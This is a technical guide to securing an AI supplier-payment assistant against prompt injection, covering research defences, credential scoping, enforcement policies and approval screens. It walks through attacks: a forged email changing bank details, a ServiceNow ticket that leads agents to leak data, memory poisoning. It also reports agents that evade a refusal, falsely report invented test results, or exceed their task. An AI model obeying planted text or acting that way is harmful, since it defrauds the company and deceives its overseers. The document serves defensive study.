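The headline claim is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent with the same policy checks. Those checks severely limit the basic agent in most settings. Averaged over the four settings, FIDES with checks completes 50% of tasks and the unprotected agent 84%, so the protection lowers the completion rate by about 34 percentage points. A better model reduces this loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, mainly because o1 handled named values better.

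The zeros in the table come from a recount. AgentDojo's own checks recorded three successful attacks on FIDES with policy checks. Costa and colleagues reviewed such cases by hand and excluded those where the software had blocked the call, the policy permitted the action, or the planted text had changed only the wording of an output. That is reasonable in a test of whether the policy held, but a company whose staff act on the assistant's summaries would still want to know about altered wording.

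Vendors have since replaced both models, but a larger study from late 2026 gives some idea of how well the results carry over. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL on 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Thirteen of them were small. The study also covers three systems in which the agent's own model writes the security rules. The rules take the form of a list of permissions in Progent, a graph of planned calls in IPIGuard, and an expected sequence with a checklist in DRIFT.

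In CapLite, ordinary software rather than the model classifies each tool as reading or writing, based on the tool's description. The model must commit to every write call before it reads any document, and a write goes through only if its recipient, amount and similar details appear exactly in the user's request.

| System | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks, of 13,935 | Tokens per run |
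|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

CaMeL's security held up well, since 17 of the 20 successful attacks were on a single small model. Its usefulness depended heavily on how well the model wrote code. On one model, 68% of runs ended without a working program. On Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, only about 3% did, and CaMeL completed 13.5 percentage points more tasks than CapLite. A badly written program makes a CaMeL task fail, whereas a bad permission list for Progent may let the attack succeed, as happened on 14 of the 15 models. None of these models is among the strongest commercial ones, so the completion rates are probably lower than a company using those would see.

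Token use varies as much as completion rates. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both 2025 designs to agents that operate a screen by clicking. It reported extra token use of 1.88 times that of the unprotected agent for CaMeL and 29.6 times for FIDES, which resends the full history to the planner at every step.

All these tests used fixed attacks, the same weakness that Nasr and colleagues exposed in tests of filters. It matters less here because rewording an attack, which can get it past a filter, can't add a call to a list that the software has already closed. An attacker who adapts will instead target the values used in those calls.

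### False values in permitted fields

Suppose the hidden instruction in Harbour Timber's email tells the quarantined model to report the amount as £64,000. In step 7, the policy engine allows the payment because the planner chose the call properly, the supplier is correct, and the amount field may hold outside values. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concede the same weakness in the example of the email to the boss, and Costa and colleagues note that a planted instruction could produce an empty summary.

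The company could require amounts to come from a trusted source too, but then the assistant could never pay an invoice, because every invoice amount comes from a supplier. The company needs a second figure from its own records, such as the purchase order, and software that compares the two when the assistant makes the tool call.

CapLite's exact matching has the same problem. It works when a user types "pay Harbour Timber £6,400", but the supplier assistant's standing instruction doesn't include a supplier or an amount, so someone would have to confirm every payment. On AgentDojo, where users often state these details, confirmation requests accounted for only 8% to 12% of CapLite's failures.

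An agent that works through a screen may be misled by a false button. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* describes fake cookie banners, which its extra checks could not reliably distinguish from real ones, and altered pixels that got past the strictest version of those checks. In both cases the plan was safe, but the agent clicked in the wrong place while carrying it out.

### When following the document is the job

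Many banking tasks in AgentDojo require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES refuses these tasks because reading the file makes the planner's input untrusted, and Costa and colleagues count the refusals as intended behaviour. They classify 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, but only 5% of the office tasks, as ones where the right sequence of tool calls depends on what the agent finds. A team can count such tasks in its own work before choosing a design.

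The difficulty also affects guardrails that estimate how much a proposed action depends on the user's request and how much on outside text. They may do this by removing each in turn and measuring how much less likely the model becomes to propose the action. They treat heavy dependence on outside text as a sign of attack. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested whether this measure can tell authorised work from an attack. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to pay Alice, and the payment is the same whether the user gives her account number or leaves the agent to look it up with a legitimate tool.

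In 24 matched cases constructed for the test, a harmless change, moving the needed value from the user's request to the tool's result, always made the action look more like an attack, whichever of two models did the scoring. Switching the payment to someone the user hadn't chosen also raised suspicion, but by less on average. The measure picks up real attacks, but no threshold separated authorised from unauthorised actions well. A threshold that flagged no authorised actions missed most of the unauthorised ones.

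The same confusion affected the decisions of AttriGuard, a complete guardrail. It blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Its final review was stricter with unauthorised actions, but 57.5% of those had already passed automatically, compared with 29.2% of the authorised ones. In a separate test of whole tasks with conflicting outside text, AttriGuard did reduce one kind of unauthorised outcome from 24.3% to 2.9%. Twenty-four constructed cases are not enough to establish how often such errors would occur in a real office.

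For the supplier assistant, the check on a payment should be whether the supplier was entitled to decide each part of it that they influenced. Checking for any outside influence would flag every legitimate payment, since each one depends on a supplier's invoice. With labels on separate values, a policy can let the supplier provide the amount but not the account, which isn't possible with a single score for the whole action.

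*ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) takes a more permissive approach and admits outside evidence step by step. The system begins by trusting only the user's request. After each tool call, a small model trained for the purpose splits the result into segments and marks each one as related or unrelated to the task. The system condenses the related segments and adds them to the trusted material, which it then uses to judge the next result. For instance, it would admit a verification code that the agent needs to log in but exclude an unrelated instruction on the same page.

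Zhang and Lu tested their system on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 long tasks in which outside sources often contain instructions the agent needs. They report that CaMeL completed none of these tasks. With GPT-4o, their system cut successful attacks from 37.80% to 4.37% and raised task completion by 10%.

Those are good results for tasks that the stricter designs can't do, but protection isn't guaranteed, because a model selects what to admit, and it selects by relevance. Zhang and Lu expect planted instructions to be irrelevant to the user's task. An order to forward the calendar would be, but a forged notice that Harbour Timber has changed banks is highly relevant to paying Harbour Timber. Once admitted, the notice would also be used to judge later messages, so a second email confirming the new account might look even more relevant. The company could reasonably use such a system to draft replies,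 but not to decide where money goes.

Most of the supplier assistant's work doesn't need this much flexibility. Suppose 360 of the 400 daily emails are invoices, questions about payment or notices of a bank change. A fixed workflow can handle those, using a quarantined model to extract the details, and staff can deal with the other 40. The company gives up some automation, but no model plans anything after an outsider's email has arrived.

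### Handoffs between stages and sessions

A good planning design can fail if another part of the system puts untrusted text back into the planner's input. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, calls this weakness trust inheritance, in which a later stage accepts an earlier stage's output as authorised because it came from inside the system. He tested four models for 41 such patterns and found, among other things, that directions given early in a conversation could take effect later, after a harmless message. The tests were text-only, with no tools connected, so they are evidence of what models will write rather than what a complete system will do. Schwarz recommends treating decoded or transformed text as untrusted until it is rechecked, and placing checks wherever text enters a plan, a tool or the memory, but he has not yet tested this defence.

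In *Agent-Fence*, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to complete systems. They ran eight agent designs on the same model, Qwen2.5-32B, and applied 14 kinds of attack gradually over several turns of a research task. They recorded a "break" when the logs showed, for example, an unauthorised tool call, an action for the wrong principal, or a goal that someone without authority had changed. The average break rate ranged from 29% for a design based on LangGraph to 51% for AutoGPT. Since all the designs used the same model, the differences should come from how they handle planning, memory, tools and delegation.

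The detailed figures are hard to reconcile. The average for authorisation confusion, in which an agent acts on the wrong party's authority, is 54%. But the comparison by design puts only one of the eight at a break rate of 30% or more in the standard configuration. Even if that one were at 100% and the other seven were just under 30%, the average would be only 39%. The two sets of figures may come from different configurations, but until that is clear, the ranking of designs deserves little weight. In a more useful experiment on two of the agents, turning off persistent memory reduced breaks from poisoned retrieval and manipulated planning by up to 35%.

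Memory is especially dangerous for CaMeL and FIDES because both depend on keeping untrusted text out of the planner's input. Suppose the company gives the supplier assistant a memory and, after reading an email, it saves the note "Harbour Timber's invoices are urgent; pay on receipt". If the orchestrator adds saved notes to the standing instructions at the start of each session, the planner's next input will include an outsider's text. Every policy check would still pass, because the software would treat that input as trusted.

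Treating memory as another knowledge source is safer. The software saves each note with the labels of the text it came from, and a later session reads the note through a tool, so the planner receives only a name for it. Preferences that should affect planning, such as payment terms, can go in a separate settings file that only named staff may edit.

Sharing a memory among several agents also makes recovery harder. Jing and colleagues describe how one agent's message can reach others through forwarding, summaries and shared storage, so a team cleaning up after an attack has to work out which agents have already used the message. In their reading of the research, dividing the memory, separating privileges and monitoring which agents communicate may stay effective longer than filtering prompts.

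### A support ticket that reached more capable agents

ServiceNow sells companies software for IT support and similar office work, including a set of AI agents called Now Assist. In 2025 Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found that a support ticket could draw several of these agents into an attack.

In Costello's test, a user who could create tickets but not read other people's created one with instructions in its description for any agent that read it. An administrator later started an agent to categorise tickets. That agent could only read and summarise tickets, but the instructions suggested finding other agents for whatever it couldn't do, and another agent on its team could change records. The agents copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection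 was on the whole time. In other tests, Costello got agents to make a malicious user an administrator and to email data out.

Three default settings made this possible. The available language models supported "discovery", in which the system looks for an agent suited to a job. Agents published to the same channel automatically joined the same team, and each newly published agent was discoverable. The agents also acted with the permissions of whoever started the interaction, here an administrator. ServiceNow's *Exploring Now Assist AI agents* describes this as a feature and adds that audit logs record what the agents do. In a case like Costello's, those logs would presumably show the copying as the administrator's work.

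ServiceNow replied that the system was working as intended and clarified its documentation (The Hacker News, 2025). According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, the company emailed customers about the risk and left the feature on by default. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue kept at MIT, lists the finding as research into a risk rather than as an incident.

The company's answer is accurate but incomplete. The agents delegated work and used the administrator's permissions as designed, and Hardy's compiler also worked as written. Acting with the asker's permissions is the right way to keep employees from reading what they shouldn't, but it doesn't stop the author of a ticket from using an administrator's permissions. The default settings leave each customer to notice this, and Costello's view that customers should have to turn the feature on themselves seems better.

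He also told AdExchanger that the only real fix is to have a human in the loop. His advice for AppOmni is less absolute. It includes human supervision for agents that can change records or send email, but also separating agents into teams, so that an agent that reads strangers' text can't call on one with greater powers. This separation limits what an injection can reach but doesn't stop it. AppOmni, which sells monitoring, also recommends using it.

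The supplier company would face the same problem if the purchasing department published an ordering agent to the channel that the supplier assistant uses. An outsider's email could then affect purchase orders through two agents, each approved by its own department. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* distinguishes between running CaMeL separately inside each agent and also restricting what the agents send to one another. The company would need to restrict the messages too. The supplier assistant could send the ordering agent an order number and a reason from a short list, both labelled as untrusted, and the ordering agent could reject any other message from it.

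## Limiting what a tool call can do

The ordering agent could reject a badly formed message from the supplier assistant, but it would carry out a well-formed one with whatever access it has. The same is true of every tool the supplier assistant calls. Agents have also exceeded the scope of their tasks with no attacker present, so the company needs limits that apply regardless of why the model proposed a call. It can restrict the credential the call uses and check the call before it runs.

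### Whose credential a call uses

A credential is the password, key or token that a program presents to show it has access. The supplier assistant, as first built, uses one service account for everything. The head of accounts could lend it her login instead, or the company could issue tokens, digital passes that each permit one task for a short time.

| Credential | What a misled assistant or a thief can reach | What it costs to run |
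|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | The mailbox, the notes, every supplier record and the payment queue, until somebody changes the password | One password to look after, and logs that show only the account's name |
| Employee's full login | Everything she can open, including systems that have nothing to do with suppliers | No new account, but the assistant stops when she leaves, and the logs mix its actions with hers |
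| Token for one task | One kind of action on one record, for a short time | Software to issue and check tokens, and a written rule for each action |

The employee's login gives broad access because the company relies on her judgement about when to use it. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, point out that an agent gets her access without that judgement. She opens one record and decides what to copy from it, while an agent can read every record the login allows and take them all into its input. When an employee asks the assistant a question, it can still search with her permissions without using her login.

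Tokens leave the least exposed, but they take the most work. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that issues a token only after checking the proposed call against a policy. In its sample banking policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and works once. Issuing a token and checking it each took a median of less than 0.1 milliseconds, so they add little computing time. The work is in writing a rule for every tool and keeping it up to date. That is manageable for the supplier assistant's few tools. A company with hundreds of tools could start with separate service accounts for reading and for each kind of change, which needs no new software.

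The assistant still needs a credential to request its first token, and a broad one would undermine the limits on what a tool call can do. Surapani and colleagues recommend that this first credential prove only which program is asking, and that the assistant receive authority to act only after software has evaluated the particular request.

An agent may also need to hand part of its authority to another agent. In AgentCap, the second agent's token must name the same action (*a*) and resource (*r*) as the first. It can't allow more calls (*b*) or expire later (*e*), and it must allow fewer further handovers (*d*):

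a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

The chain of handovers has to end because *d* falls with each one. If the supplier assistant held a token to cancel one purchase order, it could give the ordering agent permission to cancel only that order. In Costello's ServiceNow test, by contrast, the more capable agent acted with all of the administrator's permissions.

### What a valid token leaves open

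A valid token shows that its holder may take a certain kind of action, but not that anyone with authority wanted a particular action taken. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes that request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user asked only for a summary. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, because it has no way to detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

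Narrower permissions solve only part of this problem. OAuth, the usual standard for giving a program limited access to an account, expresses permissions as labels such as `email.send`, which can't specify the recipient or purpose. Extensions can add details of a single transaction, but someone must first translate the task into those details. Making access tokens expire quickly limits what a thief can do with them, but does little to stop a planted instruction, which takes effect while the token is still valid.

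Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

### What the enforcement point checks

The enforcement point receives the proposed call, the identity of the program making it, and the record of where each argument came from. It also keeps the policy and a history of earlier calls. With these it can check:

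- the caller, and on whose behalf it acts;
- the action;
- the target, such as a particular supplier's record;
- the arguments, such as an amount or an account number;
- the source of each argument;
- running totals, such as the sum paid to a supplier today.

The first two checks apply the trust boundary drawn by authority, and the fifth applies the one drawn by content. The enforcement point can then allow the call, refuse it, or hold it for a person to decide.

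The policy must not rely on facts supplied by the model. If a rule allows bank changes for "verified updates" and the model fills in the purpose, a misled model will write "verified update". AgentCap does ask the model to declare a purpose, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao use the declaration only to limit the token to a use that the policy already permits, not as proof of good behaviour.

Surapani and colleagues compare six positions for the check, from beside the model to inside the service that holds the data. A check closer to the data is harder to bypass but has less information about the task, and may receive only a credential and a request. For bank details, the company should put the final check in front of the supplier records, where every program has to pass it. The orchestrator should send the source of each argument along with the call.

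### Why it stands outside the model

A company could write the same rules into the model's standing instructions, but enforcement would then depend on the model that a forger has just misled. Millstone and colleagues at the software company Redpanda measured how much difference it makes where the rules are placed.

In a simplified version of Redpanda's enforcement system, the data owner writes a policy that sets the most any agent may do. A second policy can narrow this for a particular agent but never widen it. The software can shrink a request before it reaches the tool, and it can remove records, fields or matching text from the result before the model sees it.

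The tests used four models on 71 tasks in imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, with 3,621 trials across all configurations. A trial counted as a security failure if protected data entered the model's input, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change went through.

| Outcome | No data rules | Six rules in the prompt | Same rules plus enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any security failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
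| Protected data entered the input | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change went through | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Request fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Request fulfilled safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The rules in the prompt made the models reveal less in their answers but hardly changed what they read or did. In a comparison on one model, adding a second model to review the answers still left a failure rate of 58.6%, because the reviewer received only text written after the tools had run.

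The groups of similar tasks varied in size. When each group counts equally, the reduction in failures from enforcement is still large, at 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9) instead of 57.4.

The scoring exaggerates the fall in fulfilled requests because it counted 12 tasks as work to complete when the policy was meant to refuse ten of them and hold two. On the other 59 tasks, the agents with enforcement fulfilled about 73% of requests. Only five tasks were supposed to pass unchanged, so the study can't establish how often such a system would obstruct ordinary office work. Language models judged whether a request had been fulfilled. The researchers did not test running totals or calls that resume after a long wait for approval. A fault in their simulated systems affected 116 trials, but leaving those out barely changes the result.

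### A policy for changing bank details

This policy for the supplier company covers the call `change_bank_details`, whichever program makes it. The limits are illustrative.

1. **Caller.** Only the program that handles the verified form may make this call.
2. **Action.** The call may replace the account on an existing record. It may not add a supplier or alter a phone number or email address.
3. **Target.** The record must belong to the supplier named on the form.
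4. **Arguments.** The new account must match the form exactly as it stood when accounts confirmed it.
5. **Source.** A named person in accounts must have confirmed the change through a contact that has stayed the same on file for at least 30 days.
6. **Timing.** The confirmation must be less than two working days old, and nobody may have withdrawn it.
7. **Totals.** A supplier's account may change once in 30 days, and the company may make five such changes a day.
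8. **Anything else.** If a fact is missing or a check fails, the software refuses the call, records it and tells accounts.

Suppose Harbour Timber really does change banks and fills in the form. On another day, a forged email tells the assistant to change the company's bank details directly. IT has removed `change_bank_details` from the list of tools shown to the model, but the email gives the tool's name, so the model writes the call anyway. The orchestrator passes it on, and the service account still has permission to make the change.

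| Check | Call from the form program | Call from the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Form program: pass | Supplier assistant: fail |
| Action | Replace an account: pass | Replace an account: pass |
| Target | Same supplier as the form: pass | No form: fail |
| Arguments | Match the confirmed form: pass | Valid format, but nothing to match: fail |
| Source | Confirmed on a number three years old: pass | An outsider's email: fail |
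| Timing | Confirmed yesterday: pass | No confirmation: fail |
| Totals | First change this month: pass | First change this month: pass |
| Result | New account saved, with the form number and the confirming person's name | Record unchanged, accounts told |

Millstone and colleagues warn that if a program can still call a tool hidden from the model, the call needs a check. IT should also remove the service account's permission.

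A more careful forger might first get the phone number on file changed, then fill in the form and answer the confirming call. That attempt would pass the first four checks and fail the fifth, because the number is new. If a real employee records a confirmation she never made, the change goes through, because the enforcement point applies the rule as written and cannot detect the false record.

When AgentCap refuses a tool call, it returns the reason so that the agent can look for a permitted alternative. Redpanda's prototype returns only a failure. Returning only a failure is better for the supplier assistant, because the model might repeat the reason in its reply and show the forger which check to get past next.

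### Checking where a value came from

The fifth check in the bank policy works because the form can be compared with a record. AgentCap applies a more general version of this check to any argument that the policy author marks as sensitive, such as the recipient of a payment. It refuses the call if the argument's value appears only in untrusted text, but accepts the value if it also appears in the user's request.

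Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested this on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another collection of attacks on agents that use tools. "Clean tasks lost" is how many percentage points the task completion rate fell when there was no attack.

| Test and model | Successful attacks before | After | Clean tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 7.2 |
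| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 5.9 |

Each figure comes from a single run. Some of the remaining attacks only aimed to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls doesn't cover. Others used an argument that the policy hadn't marked as sensitive, or a source that it hadn't labelled as untrusted. The researchers finalized their AgentDojo policies before the runs, but they wrote them after reading the tool descriptions and the users' tasks. A company can't foresee its employees' requests as completely, so it should expect more mistaken refusals than the table suggests.

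AgentCap's trust score would be risky for the supplier assistant. The system starts each agent's score at 0.8, multiplies it by 0.7 after every refused call, and closes only 1% of the gap to a perfect score after each normal result. The sample policy requires 0.8 for a payment, so one refusal at the starting score would stop payments until 79 normal results had followed. Anyone who can email the assistant could use this to halt the company's payments, so the system should alert a person to repeated refusals before it shuts anything down.

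A value can also come from a trusted source without anyone having authorised its use. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a summary to her manager. The agent takes the legal team's address from the company directory instead. The directory is trustworthy and no attacker is involved, but the summary goes to the wrong people.

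IntentFlow checks the source of each important value and compares the value with what the user asked for. In 50 constructed cases with wrong values, a check on sources alone let every wrong value through, while IntentFlow stopped them all. A stricter rule, modelled on CaMeL, required the value to appear word for word in the request. It also stopped all 50, but it rejected 16 of 50 legitimate tasks, mostly because users had referred to people or services by everyday names. IntentFlow looks those names up in a directory that someone maintains by hand.

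These results come from favourable conditions. The benchmark supplied the user's intended values and identified the documents that contained attacks for the system, and the tool definitions stated which arguments mattered. When software had to infer which arguments mattered for unfamiliar tools, it missed about 26% of those that needed the strictest check. In the main test, 24 of 200 attacks succeeded, all by changing content such as an email's subject or a file's text.

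The supplier assistant could make the equivalent mistake by paying the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names. Both accounts are genuine and come from the supplier record, so a check on the source would not catch the error. The assistant has no detailed user request to compare the payment with, but the enforcement point already checks the amount against the purchase order and could confirm the supplier by matching the supplier number too.

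### Small permitted calls that add up

Suppose the company lets the assistant queue any payment under £5,000 without a purchase order. A dishonest supplier sends ten invoices for £4,900 each. Each payment is under £5,000, so all ten go through and the supplier gets £49,000. A limit of £10,000 per supplier per day would stop the third payment.

The total must stay correct when calls arrive together. If it stands at £8,000 and two payments of £1,500 arrive at the same moment, both may be checked against £8,000 and allowed, which takes the total to £11,000. The enforcement point therefore has to decide on one payment at a time for each supplier. Millstone and colleagues include this requirement in their design. They say that Redpanda's production system can apply such totals, but the version they tested can't.

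A running total of information is harder to keep than a running total of money. Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of controls against seven requirements. The requirement to limit accumulated information was the least well covered, with two families covering it partly and eight not at all. They found no method that could judge whether everything an agent had learned or disclosed so far still fitted the original task. Their ratings cover only the 89 sources they reviewed.

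For example, the contract note on Harbour Timber may contain the highest price the company would pay for a load. Harbour Timber knows that this price is one of 128 whole-pound amounts and asks by email whether the middle amount would be acceptable. Each yes or no halves the range, so by repeating the question for the remaining amounts, Harbour Timber can find the price in seven emails, even though no reply quotes the note.

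Something similar happened in the Redpanda tests, where the enforcement software hid the email addresses in a set of records, but an agent could still ask how many records had an address containing certain text. It got two matches for a company's domain, then one each for two people's names. The researchers suggest vaguer counts, minimum group sizes and a limit on the number of queries, but they tested none of these. The supplier company can protect its price limits more easily by keeping them out of the notes the assistant can read and leaving negotiation to staff.

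### Permission that changes before the action

A payment can pass every check in the morning and be wrong by the time the clerk releases the queue.

If the software looks up the supplier's account when it releases the payment, it may send the money to a different account from the one it checked. IntentFlow prevents this with a hash, a short code calculated from the tool's name and arguments. The software calculates the hash when it approves a call and again just before the tool runs, and refuses to continue if the two differ. This protects the account number only if the queue entry includes it.

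The circumstances may also have changed even if the payment hasn't. Purchasing may have cancelled the order, or accounts may have discovered that a confirmation was false, and the hash would still match. Surapani and colleagues make the same point about tokens, which can outlast the task that justified them. The enforcement point should therefore check current records against the current policy before releasing the payment. In the Redpanda prototype, a policy change doesn't cancel calls that are already waiting.

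Surapani and colleagues caution that people who are asked too often to renew permission end up granting lasting approval. Software can repeat most permission checks without asking anyone.

If the payment software doesn't respond, the orchestrator may retry the call and pay the supplier twice. A single-use token prevents this, as does a payment number that the queue accepts only once.

### A permitted read followed by a permitted send

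The supplier assistant needs permission to read contract notes and to send email, but checking each call on its own can miss a leak that uses both permissions.

AgentCap can forbid an agent from holding two such permissions in the same session. Its analyser also searches a policy in advance for pairs that combine access to sensitive data with outside communication. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, the analyser confirmed that no such pair remained. It also found two conflicting rules that made it impossible to delete a customer.

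The supplier assistant can't work under such a ban, because its replies draw on the notes. Reader labels like those in FIDES can stop a leak just before the email is sent. The company can also strip confidential fields from a note before the model receives it, but this doesn't guarantee secrecy. In four of the 1,065 Redpanda trials with full enforcement, the answer contained a protected email address that was never in the model's input. The model had worked it out from the person's name and their company's usual address format.

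A permitted tool call may also send more data than the tool needs. In one example from *ToolMinimize*, a user asks about the weather near an oncologist's office, and the agent gives the weather service the name and street address of a cancer hospital when the city would be enough. When the study gave three older models 20 everyday tasks, between 81% and 88% of their tool calls contained unnecessary personal data. Explicit privacy instructions reduced this to between 36% and 76%, depending on the model.

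The study proposes software that rewrites a tool call's arguments before they reach the tool. It can delete a field, replace an address with a city, substitute a placeholder or shorten a postcode. On 307 calls, this reduced the study's own measure of privacy cost by 81.2% to 92.0% while keeping the arguments valid for the tools. But the software must first recognise personal data, and its standard version detected only about 43% of direct identifiers such as phone numbers.

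The supplier assistant can avoid much of that guesswork. For a web request, the orchestrator can take the address from the supplier record and reject anything the model adds to it. The free text of an email is harder to limit this way.

### The tools themselves

All these checks assume that a tool does what its description says. The maker of an MCP server supplies both its code and the text the model reads. Surapani and colleagues describe three risks this creates. A malicious maker can write a description that works like a planted instruction. An honest maker can write one that is too vague, such as a description of `send_message` that doesn't limit who may receive a message. The code can also change while the description stays the same.

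When the company reviews a tool, it should record the tool's version and a hash of its description. If either changes, the company should stop loading the tool until somebody has reviewed it again. This check can't detect new code on a server run by the tool's maker, so the company should treat such a server as an outside recipient and send it only data that the maker is allowed to see. Tools that run on the company's own machines should each have their own credential and be able to reach only the files and network addresses they need, because the enforcement point can inspect the call but not everything the program does afterwards.

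MCP leaves much of this work to the company. According to Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, the November 2025 version of its authorisation rules covers access to a server but sets no standard for checking a call's purpose or the source of its arguments. Many tools also don't declare an output format that software can check. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers declared one. An enforcement point can't reliably remove a confidential field without a format that identifies it, so the company may have to write and maintain the format itself.

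The orchestrator's code, including its permission checks, can also contain mistakes. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* examined 446 published security flaws in OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer with access to its files, browser and stored passwords. The largest class, with 77 flaws, let someone bypass an authorisation check. Ten more involved a gap between checking something and using it. A program can also check permissions too late, for instance after it has already run an add-on's setup code.

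Ordinary code scanners found few of these flaws. Two widely used scanners detected 21.7% and 13.8% of the 217 flaws that the researchers had set aside for testing. With added rules written for agents, they detected 66.8% and 75.1%. The scoring was generous because it counted any warning in a file changed by the eventual repair as a detection. With the added rules, the scanners also produced more than 7,200 warnings on OpenClaw's current code, and only six of the 50 that the researchers checked by hand were real. All the evidence comes from one program, so results for other agents may differ.

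The scanners did worst on flaws that depend on what the owner intended. If a list of blocked addresses lacks an entry, the code looks exactly like correct code. A written policy, such as the one for bank details, lets a reviewer check the code against the owner's intent. The supplier company should also keep its enforcement point separate from the orchestrator and small enough for one person to read in full.

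## Using human approval where it can work

Some calls raise a question that no written rule can settle, such as whether a supplier's extra delivery charge is fair. The enforcement point can hold such a call at an approval gate. At that stage, the call is only a proposal from a model that may have read a forger's email. Once the accounts clerk clicks "approve", it becomes an action authorised by the company, and the payment software treats it as legitimate. If she clicks without checking, the gate no longer acts as a trust boundary, but the log will still record that a responsible person approved the payment.

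*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case close to the supplier assistant's work. A user asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send the outside auditor summary totals only. A planted instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool is allowed, the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a person who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

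### What the person needs

For the accounts clerk's approval to be worth having, four conditions have to hold at once.

1. She sees the real effect of the action and where the request came from. Besides the supplier's name and the amount, she needs the account number, the date it last changed, the name of the person who confirmed it, the purchase order, and the email that started the payment.

2. She has the time and the knowledge to judge it. She can compare an invoice with an order, but only the purchasing department knows whether the timber arrived.

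3. She can refuse without penalty. If her manager counts late payments and nobody counts the frauds she stops, approving is always the safer choice for her.

4. The software runs exactly what she approved. She releases the whole queue once a day, so a payment that arrives while she is reading could go out unseen. Her click should cover only the payments on her screen, and the software should compare their details again before it pays.

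It must also be clear what a refusal rules out. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether the new route complied with the refusal. Something similar could happen if the clerk refuses an invoice from Harbour Timber and the supplier resends it, because the assistant will queue it again. The software should record her refusal against the invoice number and hold any later attempt for her to review.

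### Why the agent's own summary is not evidence

An explanation written by the assistant, such as "Invoice matches the order, pay £64,000," would be convenient for the clerk but would not be an independent check on the payment. The model that writes it has read the same email as the model that proposed the payment, and is usually the same model. A forger who can change the proposal can therefore change the explanation too. In EchoLeak, for example, the planted email got the assistant to leave that email out of the answer's sources.

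Summaries can also be false when no attacker is involved. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 68% of the reports of harm or a demonstrated attack where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11%, it gave a false account, such as invented test results.

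The facts on an approval screen should therefore come from records that other software keeps. In the design by Hossain and colleagues, a recorder logs the agent's actual calls and the files used to build each new file, and never reads the agent's description of its work. For the clerk, the amount would come from the queue entry, the expected amount from the purchase order, and the account from the supplier record. A summary by the model can still help her find the right document, as long as the screen labels it as the model's and she can decide without it. Text from outsiders can also make an approval screen misleading, so the screen should visibly separate it from the facts.

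### How much a better screen helps

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's original instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Genuine requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
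| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last screen for the auditor's file showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The volunteer had to compare this with the instruction to send only totals themselves.

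Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of organising them is less certain, because the 95% interval for the difference between the last two screens runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, each screen let through 7 of 30. The researchers did not preregister their analysis and call it exploratory.

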